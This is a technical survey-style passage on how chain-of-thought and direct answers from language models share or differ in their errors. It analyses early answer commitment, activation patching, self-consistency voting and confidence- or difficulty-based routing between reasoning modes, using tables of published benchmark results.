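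Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length: four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two reasoning settings. The starting point was a forced answer with no reasoning. After each sentence of reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking block, added the opening of an answer and recorded how the model completed it.

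| Task | Items on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 8–31% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |

The paper's title describes the tool-choice results well but the mathematics results badly. Its main figure, that Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of queries, seems to be an average over all four tasks after smoothing out brief changes. On the mathematics questions alone, the same model's answer changed in more than three-quarters of cases, even after smoothing.

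If the answer never changes, both modes are right or both make the same error, which raises the overlap. Suppose half of the items have an error rate of 10% in each mode and the other half have an error rate of 50%. If errors are independent within each half, φ is 0.19. If the answers to the easier half are settled in advance, so that both modes always agree there, φ rises to 0.40. The true overlap in the experiment by Datta and colleagues is probably higher than the table indicates, because an answer that changed and then changed back also counts as a change.

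None of this proves that the written reasoning had no effect. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option. Reasoning that raised the probability of that option from 40% to 95% would count as no change, even though sampling would then produce that option far more often. Different reasoning could also have changed the answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested that possibility by planting a mistake in one sentence and letting the model continue from there. They gave each task a score that is zero if the answer never changes. Planting mistakes gave higher scores than cutting the chain short in all eight tasks. The scores were 0.07 and 0.02 on the easiest science questions, and 0.52 and 0.44 on AQuA. So the answer sometimes depended on the text even in tasks where the text usually made no difference, although some of the changes may have come from resampling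 the rest of the chain. Lanham and colleagues also note that post hoc reasoning can still be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had each of seven open reasoning models answer questions after reading chains written by each of the seven. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using question sets on which people often disagree. The choice of chain explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy across the combinations, and the choice of model reading it explained almost none.

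That makes it hard to argue that the text has no effect on the answer, but most of the effect appears only when models read the end of the chain. On MNLI, one of the question sets, the chain explained 38% of the variance when models read the first eight-tenths of it, 65% at nine-tenths and over 99% with the whole chain. The last part of a chain usually states its conclusion, so the models may have been copying it. The experiment shows that the text can decide the answer, but not how often the steps before the conclusion do.

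### Problems that need several steps

Errors that appear only in direct answers are easiest to explain on problems where each step depends on the previous result, because a one-word answer leaves no room to write down intermediate results.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering from 110 papers. On average, CoT raised accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it. The paper also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

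"To CoT or Not to CoT?" separates planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, which is carrying out the calculation. Chain-of-thought helped mainly with execution, but giving the equations to a solver program helped more. This fits the idea that direct answers fail because they lack serial steps rather than because the model misunderstands the problem.

More recent figures show a sharp divide. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small open models on 25 tasks, with direct answers about one token long.

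| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned | Qwen2.5 7B, direct | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 16% | 58% | 19% | 84% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 74% | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 62% | 71% | 74% | 76% |
| Recommending a film | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |

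On multi-step arithmetic, Llama's direct answers were right 0.4% of the time, so φ could not exceed about 0.05. Yet when the reasoned answer was wrong, the direct answer was also wrong at least 98% of the time.

### Moving a state from one run to another

Mehrafarin and Konstas also asked whether a failed direct answer could have been right with a small change inside the network. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. It works like this:

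1. The model answers a question with a chain of thought. At each token, the researchers save the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next.
2. The model starts on the same question again, this time with a prompt asking for only the answer.
3. Just before it writes its first token, the researchers replace its hidden state at one layer with a saved state from the same layer of the first run.
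4. The model continues as usual, and the researchers check whether the answer is now right.

They repeated this for every saved state, on 9,120 questions per model. Averaged over tasks, 17% of the states from Llama and 28% of those from Qwen gave the right answer. But almost every question had at least one state that did, with 350 exceptions for Llama and 192 for Qwen.

The experiment doesn't establish that the model nearly always encodes the right answer and merely fails to use it when answering directly, because the researchers needed the right answer to find out which states worked. Llama had an average of 185 states to try per question, so a few would probably succeed by luck when there are only two to five options. On the six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of Qwen's states gave the right one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

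Luck is a less likely explanation for the mathematics results on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. There, 26% of Llama's states worked, and 97% of the questions had at least one that did. But the patched model could write up to 400 tokens, so a patch might succeed by making it work through the problem instead of answering at once.

A follow-up test suggests that this does happen. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the states that worked and those that didn't into one direction, then turned the direct run's hidden state to point along it. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, higher than with CoT. With this change, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, often including short calculations. For one question it had originally answered 121, but after the change it wrote out "$21 + $50 = $71". So on mathematics the intervention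 largely turns direct answers into short reasoned ones, which supports the view that direct answers had failed because they lacked written steps.

On tasks that need no calculation, the model still answered in a few tokens, and accuracy still improved. The improvement could come from knowledge that the direct answer had failed to use, or from information about the right answer that leaked in when the researchers selected the states. The benefit disappeared when they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, and also when they trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt. Patching is weak evidence of unused knowledge until someone can find a useful direction without already having the answer.

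The same caution applies to questions that both the direct and the CoT prompt got wrong, where the directions produced the right answer on 64% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. If selection were not a problem, this would mean that most shared errors on these tasks don't come from missing knowledge.

### When reasoning replaces a better first answer

On some tasks, reasoning introduces more errors than it corrects. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this on nine datasets where a model must infer a rule from a few example inputs and outputs, then apply it to a new input. The rules covered grids of symbols, lists of numbers and invented languages. Across 16 models, direct answers were right about 30% of the time and reasoned answers about 25%. The gap was largest on the grids.

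One explanation that Zheng and colleagues tested was that a chain of thought puts too much text between the examples and the answer. They made models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. Moving the reasoning to before the examples helped, although direct answers were still better. On two datasets, however, filler reduced accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning must also have been a problem.

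The models' main weakness was finding a rule from examples; they were better at applying one they had been given. On MiniSCAN, an invented language, they both stated the right rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3% of items, but the answers they gave after reasoning were right on 16.7%. So many of the right answers followed a wrong explanation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that something like direct answering continues behind the written reasoning. That would make the two modes succeed on the same items even when the reasoning is poor. Among correct reasoned answers on MiniSCAN, the direct answer was right and the stated rule wrong 3.6 times as often as the reverse. On a set of number lists, the ratio was 7.5. This is only an association, since easy items could produce the same pattern. The models were from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be much better at stating rules.

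Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it later. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, argue that CoT can also reduce performance on tasks where thinking makes people worse. Mehrafarin and Konstas's results are consistent with this. Both of their models were less accurate with reasoning when choosing a film similar to four others and when picking a humorous misspelling of a name. On the second task, Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to 62% and Qwen's from 54% to 51%. These tasks depend on recognising a good answer, so intermediate steps may have nothing useful to compute. However, with 250 questions per task, the smaller drops could be due to chance.

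Ambiguous questions may be another case. On MNLI, where the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, reasoning lowered accuracy in five of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested. Seed-OSS-36B's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.4%. All seven models improved on two other datasets of the same kind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe, and that ambiguity led models to search in several directions and revise their answers for the worse.

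The type of task alone doesn't determine whether errors are shared, because models differ on the same kind of task. When Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one worked example, it did better without thinking on tasks that involve individual letters, such as spotting palindromes, even though these seem to call for careful steps. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with or without thinking on the four easiest of these tasks.

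### Right answers abandoned in long reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer while reasoning and then switch to a wrong one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many studies find accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. Part of the fall may be because harder problems lead to longer chains. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers have to vary the length on the same problem.

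*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B by ending their reasoning at set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. On 60 competition problems, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop equal to about half a problem.

They also read 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 67.5% of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens, then decided it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 20% of the 80 cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

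These examples show that models can change a right answer to a wrong one while reasoning, but the paper's counts of how often this happens are unreliable. From 1,000 tokens onwards, the paper reports 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. A right answer has to become wrong before it can become right again, so the first count can exceed the second by at most one per problem. That limits the difference to 60 across the 60 problems, but the reported difference is 111.

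Even a reliable count of abandoned answers wouldn't show how often the direct answer was right. A model that needed 4,000 tokens to find 220 would probably have got it wrong without reasoning, so that problem would count as a failure of both modes in a joint outcome table. Abandoned answers cause errors unique to reasoning mainly on easier questions, which the model can answer correctly without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report that extra reasoning begins to do more harm than good after about 2,000 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and about 8,000 on the hardest.

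### False descriptions and wrong conclusions

The most detailed account of errors that only reasoned answers make is Zhang's work on overlapping shapes. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters produced 3,014 cases in which the direct answer was right and the reasoned one was wrong. Zhang had two language models classify the last spatial relation in each chain, leaving out its concluding sentence. In 57% of the cases, the relation was false. In 24%, it was true but the final answer was wrong, and in 20% the chain stated no clear relation. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

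False relations were the main source of losses in most models. They accounted for 96% of losses in Qwen3-VL-8B, which typically misidentified which shape overlapped the other. The correct information seems to have been available inside the network. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states of three models identified the shape in front with 88–93% accuracy, even while the model was writing the relation.

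Once a model had written a relation, it mostly stopped using the picture. Zhang kept the chain of thought fixed, without its conclusion, and swapped the picture for one with the opposite depth order. The swap changed how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave the original answer by 62 points when it answered directly, but by only 8 points when its own reasoning was in place. This is further evidence that the text can control the answer, even when there is no stated conclusion to copy.

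Molmo-7B-D shows the other kind of failure, in which the model loses the benefit of its reasoning in the last step. On the 1,600 questions where height carried no information, the relations it wrote in its reasoning were right 93% of the time and its direct answers 88%, but its final reasoned answers were right only 75% of the time.

Most of these failures came from questions that reversed the wording. For example, a model asked whether K is behind F might write that F is in front of K, then answer no. Across the seven models, the chain stated a true relation but reached the wrong conclusion on 29.5% of reversed questions and 2.4% of questions that used the same wording. These errors should be fairly easy to catch, since anyone who reads the chain can see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

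Some of the 3,014 direct answers must have been right by luck, as there were only two options and several models scored barely above 50%. Luck matters much less for Qwen3-VL-32B, which is not among the seven. It answered 155 of the 1,600 questions wrong after reasoning, but its direct answers were right on 150 of those 155. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon lost little or no accuracy by reasoning, and all three tended to follow the picture when it contradicted what they had written. The weakness therefore isn't inherent in writing out reasoning, and it may matter less as models improve.

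### Where to expect high and low correlation

These causes lead to predictions about the error correlation within a set of questions. Few of these predictions have been tested directly, apart from the one about misleading cues.

| Kind of question | Expected φ | Direct answer when the reasoned answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, some of which the model lacks or has learned wrongly | High | Usually wrong, often in the same way |
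| Questions with a cue that misleads both modes | High | Usually wrong in the same way |
| Simple choices that the model settles before reasoning | High, but with few errors to measure | Usually the same wrong choice |
| Facts that the model has encoded but struggles to recall | Low to moderate | Usually wrong |
| Calculations with many steps | Low | Nearly always wrong |
| Patterns, recognition and spatial questions that the model answers well directly | Low | Often right |

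The first row holds only if the set contains both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. If the model knew none of them, both modes would fail on every question and φ would be undefined.

Mixing these kinds of questions can push φ below its value for any one of them, as in the earlier pooling example. For Llama 3.1 8B, an equal mix of multi-step arithmetic and film recommendations would have a φ of about −0.09 if chain-of-thought and direct errors were independent within each task.

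## Using both answers to raise accuracy

When the chain-of-thought and direct answers to a question differ, a vote between them is a tie. A third vote, a weight for each mode, or a score for the model's confidence in each answer can break it. The main alternative to voting is routing, which picks one mode's answer for each question. For both methods, the usual baseline is the accuracy of always using the chain-of-thought answer.

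### What a third vote adds

The four-type example gives a sense of what to expect. It mixes easy items, multi-step items, items that need a missing fact and items on which reasoning does harm. If every item is a yes/no question and the majority decides, the error rates are:

| Votes | Error rate | Error rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned answer | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Three reasoned answers | 14.1% | 6.6% |
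| Two reasoned answers and one direct answer | 16.8% | 11.9% |

If errors were independent, combining three reasoned answers, or two reasoned answers and a direct one, would be much more accurate than using a single reasoned answer. With the shared difficulty in the example, combining three reasoned answers improves accuracy by only 1.6 points, and combining two reasoned answers with a direct one lowers it.

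The third vote matters only when the two reasoned answers differ. If a reasoned answer fails on an item with probability θ_B, the two differ with probability 2θ_B(1 − θ_B), which averages 11.5% across all items. Picking one of the two at random would be wrong in half of these cases and give the same accuracy as a single reasoned answer, so a third vote helps only if it is wrong in fewer than half. A third reasoned answer is wrong in 36% of these cases and a direct answer in 60%.

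Direct answers are wrong on only 35.5% of all items, but the items where two chains of thought disagree are not a typical sample. The chains rarely disagree on easy items, where direct answers do well. Multi-step items make up 39% of the disagreements, and direct answers are wrong on 90% of those. On items where reasoning lowers accuracy, the direct answer is a much better tie-breaker than a third chain of thought, but those items make up only 18% of the disagreements.

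After two reasoned votes, a direct vote is better than a third reasoned one when the average of θ_B(1 − θ_B)(θ_A − θ_B) over all items is negative, where θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities of a direct and a reasoned answer. In the example, the two options work about equally well if reasoning harms 13% of items and 17% are multi-step, instead of 5% and 25%. Direct answers would still be wrong more often overall (30% against 20.5%), so the less accurate mode can be the better tie-breaker.

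All this assumes only two possible answers. On open-ended mathematics, a wrong direct answer will usually match neither reasoned answer, so it leaves the tie in place and does little harm. Weak direct votes are riskier on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where it is also easiest to get an answer without reasoning.

Weighting the votes doesn't solve the problem. For independent voters on yes/no questions, the best weight is ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), where *e* is the voter's error rate. That gives 1.68 for a reasoned answer and 0.60 for a direct one, so a direct answer could break a tie but never outvote a reasoned answer. In the example, even this is too much influence, because the direct answer breaks most ties the wrong way. Under these weights, three direct answers would outweigh one reasoned answer, but they are worth only about 1.25 independent votes because their errors have a correlation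 of 0.70.

### Voting among reasoned answers

Researchers usually take a majority vote over chain-of-thought answers only. In self-consistency, the model generates several chains of thought for the same question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the output.

In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They divided the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into 18 that mostly need symbolic reasoning and 39 that mostly need recall, guided by how often an equals sign appeared in each subject's questions. They also used math word problems from GSM8K and medical exam questions from MedMCQA.

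| Questions | Direct answer | One reasoned answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, symbolic reasoning | 75.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| MMLU, knowledge recall | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.9% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| MedMCQA | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 77.4% |

On the recall questions, voting over five answers raised accuracy by 0.73 points compared with a single reasoned answer, but took about five times as much computation. Adding fifteen more votes raised accuracy by another 0.19 points. Only the gains on MMLU were statistically significant. There may be little room for further improvement on MMLU, since Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 9% of its questions contain errors.

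Voting helps direct answers even less. In *VAA-CSEC* (2026), a study of correcting errors of meaning in Chinese text, a model that answered without reasoning scored 45.4 with greedy decoding and 45.7 with 32 votes, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A small gain is expected, because if an answer is a single token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable one, and a large vote will nearly always pick the same one. With reasoning, many different chains can lead to the same answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities, while greedy decoding follows only one chain. Sampling more direct answers therefore takes little compute, but one greedy answer already achieves most of the accuracy available without reasoning.

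Reasoning also has a drawback for voting, because it makes wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Across five benchmarks, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose by a median of 13 points with thinking on. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking and 522 without it. Scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote than concentrated ones, so one might expect self-consistency to work worse on reasoning models.

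On MATH-500, voting over eight answers from each model removed about 25% of the remaining errors for both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. The paper's explanation is that thinking also leaves fewer problems on which wrong answers can win the vote. The two Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their eight answers right on 13.6% of problems with thinking on, compared with 36.9% with thinking off.

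The same study found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence. Across seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Weighted and unweighted votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

One of its findings is that, in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer tended to accompany correct answers when thinking was off and wrong answers when it was on. Comparing a reasoned answer with a direct one on a single confidence scale could therefore favour the wrong one.

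### Varying the prompt or the method

Another option is to vary the prompts so that repeated chains are less likely to fail on the same questions. Yu and colleagues tried prompts that, for example, asked for an estimate instead of algebra or told the model to extract the relevant text before answering. The error correlation fell most on GSM8K, from an average of 0.48 to 0.31. Correlation fell in 55 of 60 cases, but majority-vote accuracy changed little.

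Differences in accuracy between prompts were part of the difficulty. Weighting each vote by its prompt's accuracy added an average of 4.4 points in the seven cases where accuracy varied most from prompt to prompt, and 1.1 points in the other 53. These figures are optimistic because the weights were estimated on the same questions used to test them. Even so, a vote between chain-of-thought and direct answers probably needs weights when their accuracy is very different, and those weights should be estimated on separate questions.

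An older experiment combined two methods that were closer in accuracy. In *Code Prompting* (2023), a model solved GSM8K problems both by reasoning in words and by writing code. If the two answers matched, that answer was final. Otherwise, the model generated an equal number of further answers by each method, and a vote decided the result. This scored 87.95%, compared with 87.49% when all the votes came from chains of thought and 83.85% when all came from code.

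Combining the code votes with the chain-of-thought votes correctly answered six more of the 1,319 questions than chain-of-thought votes alone. That gain could easily be chance, but including the weaker method did not lower accuracy. The code votes were only 3.6 points less accurate than the chain-of-thought votes, whereas GPT-4o's direct answers on the same benchmark were 37 points less accurate than its reasoned ones.

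Nogueira and colleagues measured how much majority voting improves accuracy for generated programs. They tested groups of three and five programs, written by 12 models for 224 problems, and counted a group as correct only if its majority output was right on every test. They then divided the improvement over the average single program by the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

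| Programs in each group | Share of possible gain, groups of three | Share of possible gain, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| From one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| Written under one prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Written under different prompts | 44% | 44% |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.91 with five. The starting figure seems high, since by the paper's counts only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct. The best pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS reached alone.

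The three prompts were a plain request, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Mixing them hardly helped. This comparison pools programs from all 12 models, so it is only weak evidence of what happens when one model writes the same program with and without reasoning. A program is also long enough to contain working, so the plain request doesn't produce a strictly direct answer.

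### Votes that mix reasoned and direct answers

Few studies have tested a vote that combines reasoned and direct answers from one model. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) tests a fairly similar method, which gives one language model separate prompts for factual, multi-hop, mathematical and common-sense questions and uses agreement among the answers to choose one. This method was more accurate than any single prompt on a collection of 12 question sets. But the prompts differ in more than whether the model reasons, and beating each prompt alone is easier than beating a combination of several answers from the best prompt.

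The most direct evidence that the two modes can complement each other comes from scores rather than votes. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used language models to detect unsafe text and answers not supported by their source material. They supplied the opening of the verdict and measured the probabilities of the two possible labels, either immediately or after a chain of thought, so the direct verdicts were forced and contained no reasoning.

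Reasoning made the classifiers more accurate on average but less accurate when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold where at most 1% of safe texts triggered a warning, a Llama-3-8B model trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end.

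Chegini and colleagues report that combining the scores from both modes recovers the strengths of each. For example, averaging the harmless text's scores of 9% and 99% gives 54%, which could avoid a false warning at a strict threshold. Two scores are enough because averaging needs no tie-breaker, and the direct score helps most when the reasoned one is confidently wrong. The result is about how well the scores separate safe from unsafe texts, so it doesn't imply that combining the modes would improve accuracy on multiple-choice exams.

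Another way to break a tie is to have the model reconsider. In the method of Wu, Xu and colleagues, a model answers with and without a thinking block, and if the answers differ, it thinks again with both of them in the prompt. In their counts for R1-7B on MATH-500, the two answers match on 379 of 500 problems, including 18 where both are the same wrong answer. Thinking alone is right on 77 of the other 121 problems, so the second round improves on thinking alone only if it gets more than 77 of them right. Unlike an ordinary third vote, it can find an answer that neither mode gave, which might help on the 35 problems where the two answers were different and both wrong.

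### Routing by confidence

The simplest routing rule starts with a direct answer and adds reasoning only if the model seems unsure. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested four signs of confidence:

- Perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens of its answer.
- The margin between the two most probable tokens.
- The probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false.
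- A confidence level from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer.

They used a tenth of the questions to choose thresholds that minimized reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning, then applied those thresholds to the rest. The table shows the signal that avoided the most reasoning for each model.

| Model | Always reasoning | Routed | Items that still used reasoning | Oracle |
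|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, probability of "True" | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, probability of "True" | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 83.8% |

The oracle beats always reasoning by four to five points, but the routers gained none of that. This is partly because Lewis-Lim and colleagues designed them to save tokens, but no threshold clearly beat always reasoning across the seven question sets. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B did slightly better on StrategyQA and MuSR at some thresholds. However, those thresholds were based on the confidence scores of the whole question set, and small gains at a few of many settings could be due to chance.

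The signals are still informative. If Qwen3-32B had skipped reasoning on a random 26% of items, its accuracy would have been about 79.6%, three points lower than with routing. Confidence helps find items on which the direct answer is good enough, but raising accuracy requires finding items on which the reasoned answer would be worse, which seems much harder.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their reward model. Their rule uses the gap between the probabilities of verdicts A and B, and a second measure that falls when the model gives noticeable probability to other tokens. The model switches to slow mode only if both measures are below their averages for correctly judged training examples. The last column uses the more believable figures from the paper's switching analysis.

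| Benchmark | Fast only | Slow only | Routed | Oracle, as published | Oracle, switching analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 84.4% |

The gain on JudgeBench is about four judgements out of 700. A 4-billion-parameter version of the model scored 0.05 to 0.14 points lower on each benchmark than it did in slow mode alone.

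The router caught 95.8% of the fast errors that slow mode could correct, sending 1,459 of 1,523 to slow mode. But it kept only about 8% of the right fast answers that slow mode would have got wrong. The accuracies imply that routing gave about 18 fewer right verdicts than slow mode alone over the three benchmarks. Since the router missed 64 correctable errors, it must have kept about 46 of these right answers, out of roughly 586 by the switching analysis. The model was presumably unsure about most of the others, so the rule sent them to slow mode.

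Jayarao and colleagues suggest sending easy judgements to the non-thinking mode and difficult or safety-critical ones to the thinking mode. In their results, the thinking mode was more accurate in all four categories, so routing by category could save computing time but not raise accuracy.

### Routing by agreement or difficulty

*DART* (2026) uses agreement instead of confidence. The model writes several drafts without thinking, and the router accepts their answer if they all agree. Otherwise the model thinks. With this rule, Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% on MATH-500, compared with 85.6% when it always thought. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 70.4%, compared with 71.5% when it always thought. On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 78.7%, nearly 20 points above either mode alone.

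That last result is suspicious, because Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on HumanEval with thinking than without it. It is also odd that Qwen3-14B scored 53.0% on OlympiadBench when it always thought, 18 points less than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Perhaps many of the thinking replies ran out of tokens or ended in a form that the scorer couldn't read. If so, the router gained accuracy mainly by avoiding failed replies. That is useful in practice, but we can learn little from it about whether the two modes make different reasoning mistakes. The drafts also aren't strictly direct answers, because Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still writes a lot with thinking off.

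A router can also decide before the model attempts an answer. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, had six models rate the difficulty of each question and choose whether to think fully, briefly or not at all. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, with the average number of tokens per reply in brackets. (The printed averages for Qwen3.5-9B are ten points lower than its five benchmark scores imply, so those shown here are recalculated.)

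| Model | No thinking | Always thinking | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% (5,500) | 50.9% (16,400) | 54.0% (14,300) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.3% (2,400) | 73.9% (8,900) | 77.8% (7,400) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% (1,700) | 67.4% (3,200) | 68.9% (2,700) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.7% (14,000) | 11.8% (26,600) | 14.0% (24,700) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.5% (800) | 36.4% (19,700) | 29.2% (9,100) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0% (900) | 51.5% (13,500) | 39.2% (7,400) |

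The rows are ordered by the accuracy gap between the two fixed modes. Routing beat both modes on the three models with the smallest gaps and fell short of the better mode on the other three. This makes sense because nearly every switch away from a far more accurate mode is a mistake. Even a mediocre router can improve accuracy when the modes are about equal.

GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B wrote the shortest replies with thinking off, so their results come closest to comparing reasoned and direct answers. On both models, the router did no better than choosing at random whether to turn thinking on. With GPT-OSS-20B, turning thinking on for a random 44% of questions would have used the same number of tokens as the router and scored about 29.7%. With Seed-OSS-36B, random choice with matched token use would have scored 39.6%.

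Even where routing won, a simpler rule might have done as well. Qwen3.5-9B was better with thinking on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and better without it on MATH-500 and both coding benchmarks. Using the better mode for each benchmark would have given 56.0%, two points more than the router, but choosing that mode requires knowing the results in advance. Ning and colleagues also tried a prompt that let the model adjust the length of its reasoning within a single reply, which was more accurate than the router on five of the six models.

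Training the Qwen3.5-9B router by reinforcement learning cut its token use by 65% but changed its accuracy by no more than one or two points. So training improved the router mainly by teaching it when to skip reasoning.

### Why oracle gains are out of reach

An oracle chooses between the two answers based on whether each is correct, while a router can at best use each mode's probability of failing. Suppose that both modes fail half the time on some item, independently of each other. The oracle is right 75% of the time, because it needs only one correct answer. A router that must choose a mode is right 50% of the time, even if it has the exact failure probabilities.

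In general, the oracle's error rate is the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and the best possible router's is the average of the smaller of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). In the four-type example, these are 10.7% and 13.2%, compared with 15.7% for always reasoning. So even a router given every exact failure probability gets only half of the oracle's five-point gain, all of it from the 5% of items harmed by reasoning. This limit doesn't apply to a method that uses both answers to choose between them, because an answer may contain signs that it is wrong, such as an arithmetic error.

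Real routers have to predict which items reasoning will harm, and false alarms can make even a seemingly good detector lower accuracy. Suppose a detector in the four-type example finds 80% of the harmed items and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Using direct answers on the flagged items would gain 2.0 points on the harmed items and lose 2.2 points elsewhere, mostly on multi-step problems, for a net loss of 0.2 points.

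On the seven question sets that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, only Qwen3-32B's reasoned answer was right on 20.1% of items, and only its direct answer was right on 4.1%. When exactly one answer was right, it was the direct one 17% of the time. To raise accuracy, a router has to find a group of items where the direct answer is right in more than half of such cases. Lucky guesses make this harder, because nothing about a question can show in advance that a guess will succeed.

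### Comparing methods at equal cost

A direct answer costs very little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for a fast verdict from their 8-billion-parameter model and 27 seconds for a slow one, about 230 times as long. The cost of a method is therefore roughly the number of chains of thought it uses. For the four-type example, with yes/no questions, some of the options compare as follows:

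| Method | Average chains per item | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned answer | 1.0 | 15.7% |
| One answer from each mode; if they differ, a second reasoned answer decides | 1.3 | 16.8% |
| One answer from each mode; if they differ, the majority of three reasoned answers decides | 1.6 | 15.5% |
| Two reasoned answers; if they differ, a third decides | 2.1 | 14.1% |
| Direct answers for easy and harmed items, one reasoned answer for the rest | 0.35 | 15.0% |
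| Direct answers for easy and harmed items, up to three reasoned votes for the rest | 0.8 | 14.1% |

Asking for a second reasoned answer when the modes differ takes 30% more compute than one chain and lowers accuracy. The methods in the last two rows use compute much more efficiently, but they assume a router that always recognises the kind of item. The router's main advantage is that it matches the accuracy of voting on every item with well under half as many chains.

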